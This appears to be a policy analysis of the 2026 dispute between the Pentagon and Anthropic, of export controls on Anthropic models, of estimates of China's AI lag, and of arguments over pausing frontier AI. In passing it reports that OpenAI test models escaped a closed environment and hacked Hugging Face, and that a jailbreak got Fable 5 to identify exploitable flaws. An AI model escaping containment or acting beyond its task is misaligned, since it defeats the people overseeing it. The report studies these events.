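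The Air Force gave contractors contradictory instructions. In mid-July it told many of the largest to remove Anthropic's products from the software for their weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk their business with the Pentagon. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and warned that the guidance might change again depending on the outcome of the lawsuits. A Pentagon official called the August message temporary and the ban absolute. The lawsuits may fully explain the reversal, but the Air Force may also have found that its suppliers could not remove Claude so quickly without disrupting their work.

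### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The table draws on National Law Review and *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code governing the military | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
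| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Hegseth's motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | The failure of contract talks |

In the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage" in an emergency, as reported in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and objected to applying it to an American company that openly built safety limits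 into its product.

Katsas also relied on an episode in which an Anthropic executive raised concerns about Claude's role in an overseas military operation. The inquiry alarmed the Pentagon and the contractor that supplied the software, according to a passage of the ruling that appears in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. Anthropic had said in March that it never objected to particular operations. Both accounts could be true if the executive asked a question that officials heard as a threat.

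Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers found weaknesses in the government's case. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivering it, and Anthropic had already fixed the refusals the court cited. The judges still thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges had apparently not decided by early December.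 The California judge had permanently blocked one designation, but the other remained in force, so the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic.

### Why the NSA kept using Mythos

In April 2026, weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Because criminals and foreign spies could misuse that ability, Anthropic at first limited access to about 40 organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. The news site Axios soon reported that the NSA was one of them, according to Business Today's *Despite blacklist, NSA is reportedly using Anthropic’s Mythos*. On April 17, Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary to discuss government use of the model.

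The NSA has an obvious use for a tool like Mythos because it both defends networks and breaks into them. Senior NSA officials argued that weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder to find and fix without the model. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could help it get into well-protected foreign networks, and its targets included China and Russia. A senior official who had recently left the government told the Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament."

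The Pentagon let the NSA continue using Mythos on an "experimental" basis. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model, although it was unclear whether they helped with live operations. The NSA would not confirm the report.

This arrangement is in tension with the Pentagon's argument in court. It does not plainly contradict that argument, because an agency can keep an experimental tool away from weapons, and the D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the government's remaining work with Anthropic was limited. Still, searching the military's own networks for vulnerabilities is sensitive work to share with a company that the Pentagon calls a security risk. The terms of the NSA's access do not appear to be public. If they include Anthropic's two conditions, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has accepted terms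 that Pentagon leaders say no supplier may demand.

Some claims about Mythos were exaggerated. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. A US official later told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the official described the work as red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack a network to find its faults before an enemy does. The case for Mythos does not depend on Warner's account. By Anthropic's own count, its Glasswing partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

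### Explaining the leadership and the NSA

Niskanen's theory that bureaucrats try to maximize their budgets predicts neither position. Hegseth did not get a larger budget by dropping Anthropic, and the NSA was defending its access to a tool, which is hard to connect to any increase in its funding.

Broader institutional incentives explain the ban and the NSA's use of Mythos better. Posen described military organizations as protecting their independence, and Hegseth gave up a leading supplier rather than let it limit his choices. He gave up less than it seems, because competitors were ready to replace Claude. An official told the Times that the Pentagon had integrated a new Google model within four days of its commercial release. Hegseth also gained bargaining power, since every other supplier could see what might happen if it insisted on conditions. The NSA would have to answer for a successful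 attack on the networks it protects, and it wanted the best tool for preventing one. Allison would have expected each office to see the dispute from its own position.

However, the incentive explanation fits partly because we already know what each office chose. Institutional incentives could also have explained the opposite choices, with Hegseth keeping Claude to help his troops and the NSA rejecting it to avoid depending on a private company. The theory is better at predicting that offices will disagree than at predicting which side each will take.

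Strategic judgment about China explains the NSA's position well. An analyst with no loyalty to the agency could also conclude that China would soon have a similar tool and that American networks needed repairing before then. Because the NSA's mission and strategic judgment support the same position, this case doesn't show which one led the agency to it.

The leadership's position is harder to explain as a judgment about China. Mythos, which came after the ban, was new evidence that losing Anthropic would be harmful. But in May, when a Times reporter asked Michael whether the company could do anything to return to favor, he answered, "not at the Department of War." The exception for the NSA shows that the leaders responded somewhat to this evidence, but only where losing Anthropic would do the most harm.

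The best strategic defense of the ban is that a slightly weaker model is better than one that might refuse an order during a war with China. That would justify canceling Anthropic's contract and keeping Claude out of weapons. It is a weaker reason to stop a contractor's programmers from using Claude for defense work, because a model's refusals do not carry over into code it has already written. Officials could reply that they cannot check every use at every contractor, but the ban looks more like a punishment as it gets wider.

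The two courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive for the ban. Judge Rita Lin in California found that he had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, while the judges in Washington, D.C., thought he was reacting to the company's refusal of his terms. Both motives have more to do with the Pentagon's relationship with a supplier than with China.

Political direction explains how the ban began, since Trump and Hegseth announced it on the same day, but not why the Pentagon was still so hostile in September. By then Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was describing the government's quarrel with Anthropic as a "kerfuffle" that was over. Michael said he was glad the company had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government" but insisted that the Pentagon's needs were different. Trump could have ordered the Pentagon to end its dispute with Anthropic and apparently did not, so its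 leaders were acting at least with his permission. Political direction also poorly explains why the NSA began using a new Anthropic model during the months set aside for removing the old ones.

Former officials were freer to speak than serving ones. In October, Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former national security officials asked the full court to rehear the case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Their support counts somewhat against the claim that competition with China required the ban. But Panetta served in Democratic administrations, and in November a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon.

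### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, using the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards against misuse. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

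The government was apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), Amazon researchers had reported that they could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that an attacker might exploit. Thomas and colleagues report a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China or Russia could misuse advanced models.

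Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the order.

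In late June the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted all the controls. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The suspension had lasted less than three weeks.

The order is weak evidence about what the security agencies want. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that the talks involved the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models and the White House's cyber office. Neither the Pentagon nor the NSA appears to have asked for the controls. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 because of them, and Defense One reports that the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing. The White House seems to have temporarily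 taken these tools from some of the people who had argued against giving them up. If the NSA had designed the order, it would presumably have protected its own access.

Other defenders also lost access. Allied governments were caught off guard, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, which also repeats Warner's mistaken claim. Danny Jenkins, who runs ThreatLocker, complained that the controls restricted only organizations that urgently needed to test their own systems. His company sells security software, but the NSA's experience supports his point.

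### Limits the government will accept

The June order restricted who could use a finished model but left Anthropic free to train the next one, so it hardly counts as restraint. If it had lasted, it could have slowed development indirectly, because laboratories pay for new models partly by selling current ones.

In August the administration went further and told the leading AI laboratories that it would review new models before release. The Times reported that officials wanted to ensure the models could not help make biological weapons, break into classified systems or penetrate the networks that control nuclear weapons. As recently as May, Trump had scrapped a draft order requiring a government safety review, after David Sacks, who was or had been his AI adviser, and others argued that its 90-day process would help China.

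New evidence may explain part of that change, since officials told the Times that Mythos had frightened people inside the administration. But Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so the model's abilities were already public when Trump rejected the earlier review. The August version may have been easier to accept because it listed fewer dangers, and Sacks had left the government by then.

The list also fits the earlier argument about blame, since security agencies would be blamed for a break-in to classified or nuclear systems. But an official with no stake in the matter might choose the same priorities, because an attack on nuclear command networks could be catastrophic and testers can check whether an AI model is able to carry one out.

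The review exempted open models, which users can download and modify, including many made by Chinese companies. This was its largest gap, and China does not explain it. Washington cannot force a Chinese laboratory to submit its work, but an executive briefed on the policy told the Times that open models could be just as dangerous as the ones under review. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official at the Council on Foreign Relations, complained that the administration had loosened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China and then, in June, used its first export controls on a model against an American company.

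## Official claims about Chinese AI compared with the evidence

Officials who oppose slowing American AI nearly always cite China as the reason. The security agencies' written statements about Chinese AI are calmer than many speeches on the subject, and officials' usual figure for the American lead is close to outside estimates. Claims about how the Chinese military uses AI are much harder to check.

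### The two annual reports

In its March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), which includes the CIA and the NSA, called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote that China aims to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified about the assessment to the House intelligence committee on March 19 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

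Both claims are well supported. The Chinese government set the 2030 goal in a plan it published in 2017. The agencies did not estimate how likely China is to reach it. They also wrote that the United States leads in AI innovation, including chip design, but did not quantify the lead.

In this document, the agencies gave the dangers of AI nearly as much space as they gave China. They called it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and wanted engineers to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before it is widely deployed. If institutional incentives governed what agencies write, we would expect them to warn much more strongly about Chinese AI than about accidents, but the warnings here do not differ that much.

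Some of this moderation is missing from commentary on the 2026 assessment. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says the assessment describes a coordinated, national-level Chinese strategy to become the most influential AI power. The assessment's AI section contains no such description. The wording is close to the 2025 edition, so this may be a mix-up between the two editions. The agencies seem to have toned down their language from 2025 to 2026.

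The Pentagon's latest report on Chinese military power, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), came out on December 23 and states that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes a more specific claim, that Chinese progress on large language models in 2024 had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones. That was true, but the information was a year old when Congress received it, and "narrowed" does not specify how large a gap remained.

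The two reports differ most on Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Pentagon officials wrote that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Three months later, the intelligence agencies wrote that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and know that a landing would carry a high risk of failure. Both statements can be true, since a country can prepare for a war it has not decided to start. Still, the theory of institutional incentives predicts this difference in emphasis, with the department that buys weapons stressing China's preparations and the agencies whose main job is accuracy stressing the reasons to doubt an invasion.

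But Pentagon officials also included facts that make China look weaker. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, lists the removal of many Chinese generals and admirals, some not previously known to the public, and the sinking of a Chinese navy vessel at its pier. Officials wrote in the preface that relations with China were stronger than they had been in many years and that America did not want to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China." President Trump was seeking trade agreements with Chinese President Xi Jinping at the time, so the preface's tone probably reflects political direction more than any new evidence about Chinese forces.

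Some outsiders think the agencies are too calm. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank with hawkish views on China, argued in a foreign policy magazine that the agencies understated cyber risks and China's strategy toward Taiwan. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) accuses them of continuing to underestimate America's adversaries. The belief that officials inflate every threat doesn't explain why a think tank with no agency budget to defend was more alarmed than they were.

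### How far behind Chinese models are

People usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI as a lag, the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. Tarun Chhabra and Sasha Baker, who run national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their estimates in the summer of 2026 on a Stanford podcast, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* gives the shortest estimate.

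| Estimated lag | Whose estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 months | Opinion article in The Cipher Brief | Frontier models, with no source or method given |
| 3–6 months | DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, when it released its V4 model | Open Chinese models and the best closed American ones |
| About 6 months | People in and around the Trump administration | The overall American lead, with no published method |
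| About 6 months | Baker | The best models on each side, as a "best guess" |
| 6–9 months | Chhabra | The best models on each side |
| About 7 months | Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress | A broader estimate of the same gap |

The DeepSeek and Epoch AI figures appear in the other Cipher Brief article, and the administration's figure comes from the New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

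The administration's estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones is in the middle of the range of estimates. It shows no error comparable to the Air Force's missile gap estimates, which were many times too high. Its agreement with other estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because officials probably get much of their information from the American laboratories. The figures from DeepSeek and Epoch AI are a better check.

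Anthropic and OpenAI both want the US government's help against Chinese copying, and Anthropic also wants it to keep restricting chip exports. These requests sound more urgent if the companies' lead over Chinese developers is small. But both companies also compete with cheaper Chinese models, which gives them a reason to claim a large lead.

The size of the lag also depends on the test, since a Chinese model may be two months behind at writing code and a year behind at something else. Outsiders can compare only the models they can use. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models it does not release, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. American laboratories also hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

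Part of the dispute is about distillation, in which a laboratory puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be about 18 months if Chinese laboratories could not do this with American models. Baker agreed that distillation helps them but said China's many talented researchers would have very capable models without it. Nobody can check the 18-month figure, because it describes a situation that never existed.

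Warnings about the future are harder to judge than estimates of the present gap. In Defense One's *‘All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race* (2025), Radha Plumb, who had recently led the Pentagon's AI office, said America might lose its technological superiority to China if it did not develop and deploy AI faster. That is possible, but her warning is hard to disprove, because she could credit acceleration if America kept its lead and blame slowness if it did not. The warning is still some evidence that she believed it, because she had left the government and no longer had to repeat its policy.

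### Chips, electricity and money

China's main weakness is computing power. As Chhabra put it, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." He pointed out that the heads of China's top laboratories complain about their access to chips, and that the makers of two new Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, were already having trouble meeting demand. Experts told the New York Times that China is probably years behind in making advanced chips.

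Chinese laboratories have ways around the shortage. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who hosted the podcast, mentioned smuggled Nvidia chips and computing power rented from data centers in countries such as Malaysia. China also has plenty of electricity, and Chhabra estimated that it is adding seven or eight times as much capacity as the United States.

American technology companies planned to spend more than $500 billion a year on AI equipment and buildings from 2025 to 2027, according to the opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Some of that spending may be wasteful. The same article reports that China leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies tracked by an Australian think tank. The tracker counts influential research papers, so it is evidence of scientific strength but does not show who has better chips or weapons.

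The U.S. government's chip export decisions do not suggest that it thinks every month of the lead matters. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia from selling one of the last AI chips it could still offer in China. The administration reversed the decision in July, after Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, on the condition that the government receive a share of the revenue. The Commerce Department later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but Beijing steered them toward Chinese suppliers, and Nvidia had delivered none when The Cipher Brief reported on the approvals.

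The strategic argument for selling the chips is that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American technology. But Chhabra thinks China might already be ahead without export controls. An official who believes that and also says America cannot risk a short pause should oppose the sales. These decisions are stronger evidence against strategic judgment as an explanation for the president's policy than for defense officials' views, because the White House and the Commerce Department made them.

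### What the Chinese military does with AI

A country can lead in developing AI models but trail in using them. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 ranked the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore. Those figures cover civilian use, but armed forces are at least as slow to change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues, as Paul Scharre does, that adoption will decide which military wins.

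The intelligence agencies wrote that China is driving AI adoption "at scale" at home and abroad. Commercial figures support this. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, though one developer may account for many downloads. These figures do not measure the Chinese military's use of AI.

Most of the evidence on military use of AI suggests that the United States is ahead of China. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes China's military as behind overall but investing heavily in a few areas. An analyst in Taiwan told the newspaper that China may have passed the United States in AI for drone swarms. American forces, however, have used AI to help choose thousands of targets in Iran, while China has not fought a major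 war since 1979.

In the Pentagon report, officials wrote that the Chinese military works with private companies and universities, which gives it "an opportunity" to put new commercial AI into its systems. This claim is careful and probably correct, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim that the military has already done so. In one fairly mundane case, the Chinese military is using DeepSeek's models to modernize its health care, according to researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

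Purchase records are more informative than parades and speeches. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University, examined Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and identified 343 AI contracts. It estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the Pentagon was spending on AI research. The findings support the official claim that China takes military AI seriously, but not the idea that it was vastly outspending America. The records are now old and exclude secret purchases.

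Chinese officers often sound less impressed by China's forces than American officials do. For years, China's military press has criticized commanders for "five incapables", including an inability to judge a situation or make decisions in battle. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown, describes concerns about poor data, vulnerable networks and weak testing among writers in Chinese military journals. The Pentagon's 2024 report cited Chinese military researchers who complained that they lacked staff with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing propaganda for foreigners.

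These complaints warrant as much caution as American warnings. A Chinese officer who says his unit is behind may want a larger budget, and party leaders encourage criticism of bad habits. The removal of so many senior officers is stronger evidence of trouble, because purges of that size are damaging. The purges might make the force more honest in the long run, but commanders who fear for their jobs are unlikely to experiment with untested software.

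Stokes (2024), a think-tank researcher, told a congressional commission that China's military uses of AI were "shrouded in secrecy" and that the technology is hard to assess because it is mostly intangible. American officials may have relevant secret evidence, but until they publish it, public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the claim that the Chinese military is ahead or nearly ahead in AI.

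### When officials underestimated China

Some of the largest errors U.S. officials have made about China underestimated its strength, although officials who inflate threats would usually be expected to overstate it. In the summer of 2021, China tested hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can carry nuclear weapons. The tests reportedly surprised American intelligence officials, according to Fox News' *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch*.

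The Pentagon also underestimated China's nuclear buildup. In 2020 it put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double over ten years, but three years later it estimated that China already had more than 500 warheads. The Pentagon later recognized that production had slowed. After its latest report, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted analysts on the slowdown, including Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought Beijing might feel less threatened by America than it had around 2021.

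The Pentagon has revised its estimates of China's nuclear weapons when the evidence changed, as officials acting on strategic judgment should. They may not be as careful about AI, where exaggeration is harder to detect.

Past underestimates can also lead officials to exaggerate later threats. After a surprise, the penalty for missing the next threat seems larger, so officials have more reason to warn early. Alarm can easily spread from one technology to another. In the Fox News interview about the missile tests, Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer, called China's growing AI and technology capabilities "an existential threat to our kids." He was probably sincere, since he had resigned partly because he thought the Pentagon neglected innovation, but a missile test is very weak evidence about Chinese AI.

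### Jack Shanahan's warning

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who was Project Maven's first director, has warned of another missile gap over Chinese AI. In July 2025 he also challenged the idea of an "AI arms race" on *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) makes the same comparison and argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread what China can do.

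Shanahan's warning deserves weight because it is not what one would expect from someone with his career. He also takes the technology seriously, having told senators in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023) that AI could rival the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026), he discussed unofficial AI talks between Americans and Chinese. But he retired in 2020 and may not have seen what current officials have seen.

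The comparison with the missile gap does not fit claims about current AI models, because the agencies say that America is ahead and the usual estimate of its lead is about right. It fits better for predictions about Chinese military power several years from now. As with the forecasts of Soviet missiles for 1963, there is little evidence to limit those predictions, and the military budget depends on them.

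### The strategic argument

The strategic case against slowing American AI depends on four premises:

1. China is close behind the United States in frontier AI.
2. A lead in frontier AI brings a significant military advantage.
3. China would not stop if the United States did, or nobody could verify that it had stopped.
4. The harm of falling behind is greater than the risk of going on.

The argument is most convincing for hacking. Chinese hackers broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids before today's models existed, and The New York Times reported that China may be months away from a model as capable as Mythos. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first country to get such tools gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. That country can repair its own networks before anyone attacks them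 and hide ways into an enemy's. If China got the tools first, it could hide ways into American networks, perhaps shortly before a war over Taiwan. A promise from Beijing to stop developing them would offer little reassurance if its laboratories could continue in secret.

The evidence about China bears most directly on the claim that China is close behind America in AI, and it supports that claim. The size of the gap affects how much America would give up by pausing, but it doesn't settle whether America should pause. If China were 18 months behind, America could pause for a while and stay well ahead. If China is only two or three months behind, a pause would soon use up the lead, but America would not have much time to exploit the lead even if it continued.

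Whether a lead in AI brings military advantage depends mostly on the technology and how fast armed forces can absorb it. The Cipher Brief's news article calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. The magazine's opinion writer adds that the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model, and that the newest model may not suit the particular tasks the military needs it for. This is a good reason to doubt that a six-month lead matters much for targeting, logistics and drones.

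Hacking is different because the tools are useful almost at once. The NSA was using Mythos within weeks of its announcement, and Chhabra argued that six to nine months with superior cyber abilities matter a great deal. But the NSA could keep using its existing models during a pause in building new ones. It could continue repairing American networks, though without a stronger model to find the flaws that Mythos missed.

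The evidence on whether China would stop is mixed. The New York Times reported that some Chinese officials have privately discussed a form of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former White House adviser on China, said Beijing appeared more willing to discuss AI than nuclear weapons or missile defense because it knows it is behind. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep non-state groups from getting the most powerful models. Chhabra expects that the Communist Party's desire for control may at some point make it worry about releasing powerful open models.

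None of this shows that China would stop training frontier models. The country that is behind gains most when its rival pauses, so China's interest in limits could be sincere or merely convenient. Bessent said productive talks were possible "because we are in the lead." If he is right, U.S. officials could negotiate limits while the lead lasts, or try to extend it first and negotiate later. China's behavior so far is consistent with either plan.

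Verification is partly a technical problem, because even a Chinese government that wanted an agreement would need a way to prove that it was complying. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than the software inside a drone. But Kahl's examples of smuggled chips and rented foreign data centers show how a country might cheat. An inspector who found a large data center would also have to learn whether it was training a new model or running an old one.

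The final premise compares the danger from China with the danger that an American laboratory will lose control of its own system. Estimates of how far Chinese models lag don't show how likely that loss of control is, so an official could be right about every fact concerning China and still be wrong to oppose a pause. The two dangers are connected in one way, however. Baker said that laboratories that copy American abilities often leave out the safeguards, so if Chinese models led, the leading models might also be easier to misuse.

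CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons." Officials can use this comparison to argue for staying ahead, but it also supports caution, because a technology that dangerous would also be a threat if it escaped control in America. An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief draws on the history of nuclear weapons to recommend copying Cold War arms control agreements.

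### What a pause would cost

Suppose that America leads by six months, and that its laboratories stop all progress while China's continue. The lead left at the end is

L − r × T,

where L is the lead at the start in months, T is the length of the pause in months, and r is China's speed during the pause as a share of its normal speed. If China keeps its pace, r is 1. If it depends on copying American models and has fewer new ones to copy, r might be 0.5, though that number is only an assumption.

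| American pause | Result if China keeps its pace | Result if China advances at half its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months of lead left, half used up | 4.5 months left, a quarter used up |
| 6 months | No lead left | 3 months left, half used up |
| 12 months | China is 6 months ahead | No lead left |

The table measures the lead in months of progress at normal speed. America could keep half of a six-month lead if it paused for three months while China continued at normal speed, or for six months while China advanced at half speed.

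Assuming a steady half pace is probably too simple. Chinese laboratories could keep copying the best American models for some time after a pause began, and would slow down as they caught up. If they kept their full pace for three months and then fell to half, they would close half of a six-month gap in the first three months and the rest in another six, so the lead would last nine months. As Chhabra noted, copying leaves a laboratory behind the one it copies, so China would have to make advances of its own to move ahead during a 12-month pause. Baker's comments about Chinese researchers suggest that they could make some.

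The estimated size of the current lead matters as much as the length of the pause. If China keeps its pace, a three-month pause would reduce a nine-month lead to six months and eliminate a lead of two or three months. A real pause might reduce the lead by less than the table shows, because laboratories could stop their largest training runs and continue other research. It could reduce the lead by more if the American government sold China many more advanced chips during the pause.

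All of these figures are for a pause by America alone. If both countries paused for the same length of time and kept their word, the lead would still be six months at the end.

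## How security officials answered the 2026 calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, people who build frontier AI began asking for a slower pace, and most of their proposals included other countries. The security officials who answered in public rejected a slowdown, mostly arguing as though America would slow down alone. America could lose its lead that way, but the lead would stay about the same if China slowed down too.

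Security officials' answers are more direct evidence of their views on restraint than the Pentagon's purchases, because the calls to slow down were about how fast the laboratories should build new models.

### What the laboratories' employees and Dario Amodei proposed

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had broken out of a closed environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The letter's signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's cofounders (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

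The signers asked for American support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to the text reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They thought the laboratories might soon hand much of that research to AI systems, and they wanted a way to slow the process if it became dangerous. They also wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the need to pace development with White House officials.

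Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on September 12, calling on laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he did so because laboratories were increasingly using AI to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents could do beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

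The main proposals gave China different roles.

| Proposal | What would happen | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 28 | Governments prepare tools for slowing automated AI research later | Open to it, as part of an international effort |
| Amodei's essay, September 12 | Outside evaluators work inside each laboratory, then companies in democracies agree on standards and limits | Negotiations as a third step, with chip controls so that it cannot overtake America |
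| Bernie Sanders's bill, September 23 | Law pauses advanced AI until safeguards are in place | None in the bill as reported, though Sanders also wants an agreement between Trump and Xi |

The government had already restricted new models that year. Fortune (2026) reported that, besides the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* notes that both companies complied voluntarily. The administration was therefore willing to hold back finished models on security grounds, and the dispute was about whether to slow development of later ones.

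### What serving officials said

Two days before Amodei's essay appeared, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded at a defense industry conference to Jacob Coxon. Coxon, an engineer who had just left Anthropic, had written that AI insiders believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Michael said people easily get caught in a "doom loop" of fears about jobs and human extinction. He said the free market, along with cooperation among companies and with the government, could reduce the possible harms, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal.

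After the essay, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks. Politico reported his remarks, and the Hungarian newspaper Népszava relayed them in *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026). Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, responded at a news event on September 23, hours before Xi arrived in the United States.

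Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, answered the calls to slow down most often. He rejected a pause on CNBC on September 30, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He then spoke to the Wall Street Journal on October 3, the day before President Trump put him in charge of the government's AI policy, and returned to CNBC on October 16.

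| Official | Date in 2026 | About rivals | About the risks of AI | About mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | September 10 | Nothing reported | Fears feed on each other, and markets and cooperation can reduce harm | Nothing reported on the pace of AI |
| Meink | Reported September 17 | America cannot lose this race | Nothing reported | Winning is a leading military and economic task |
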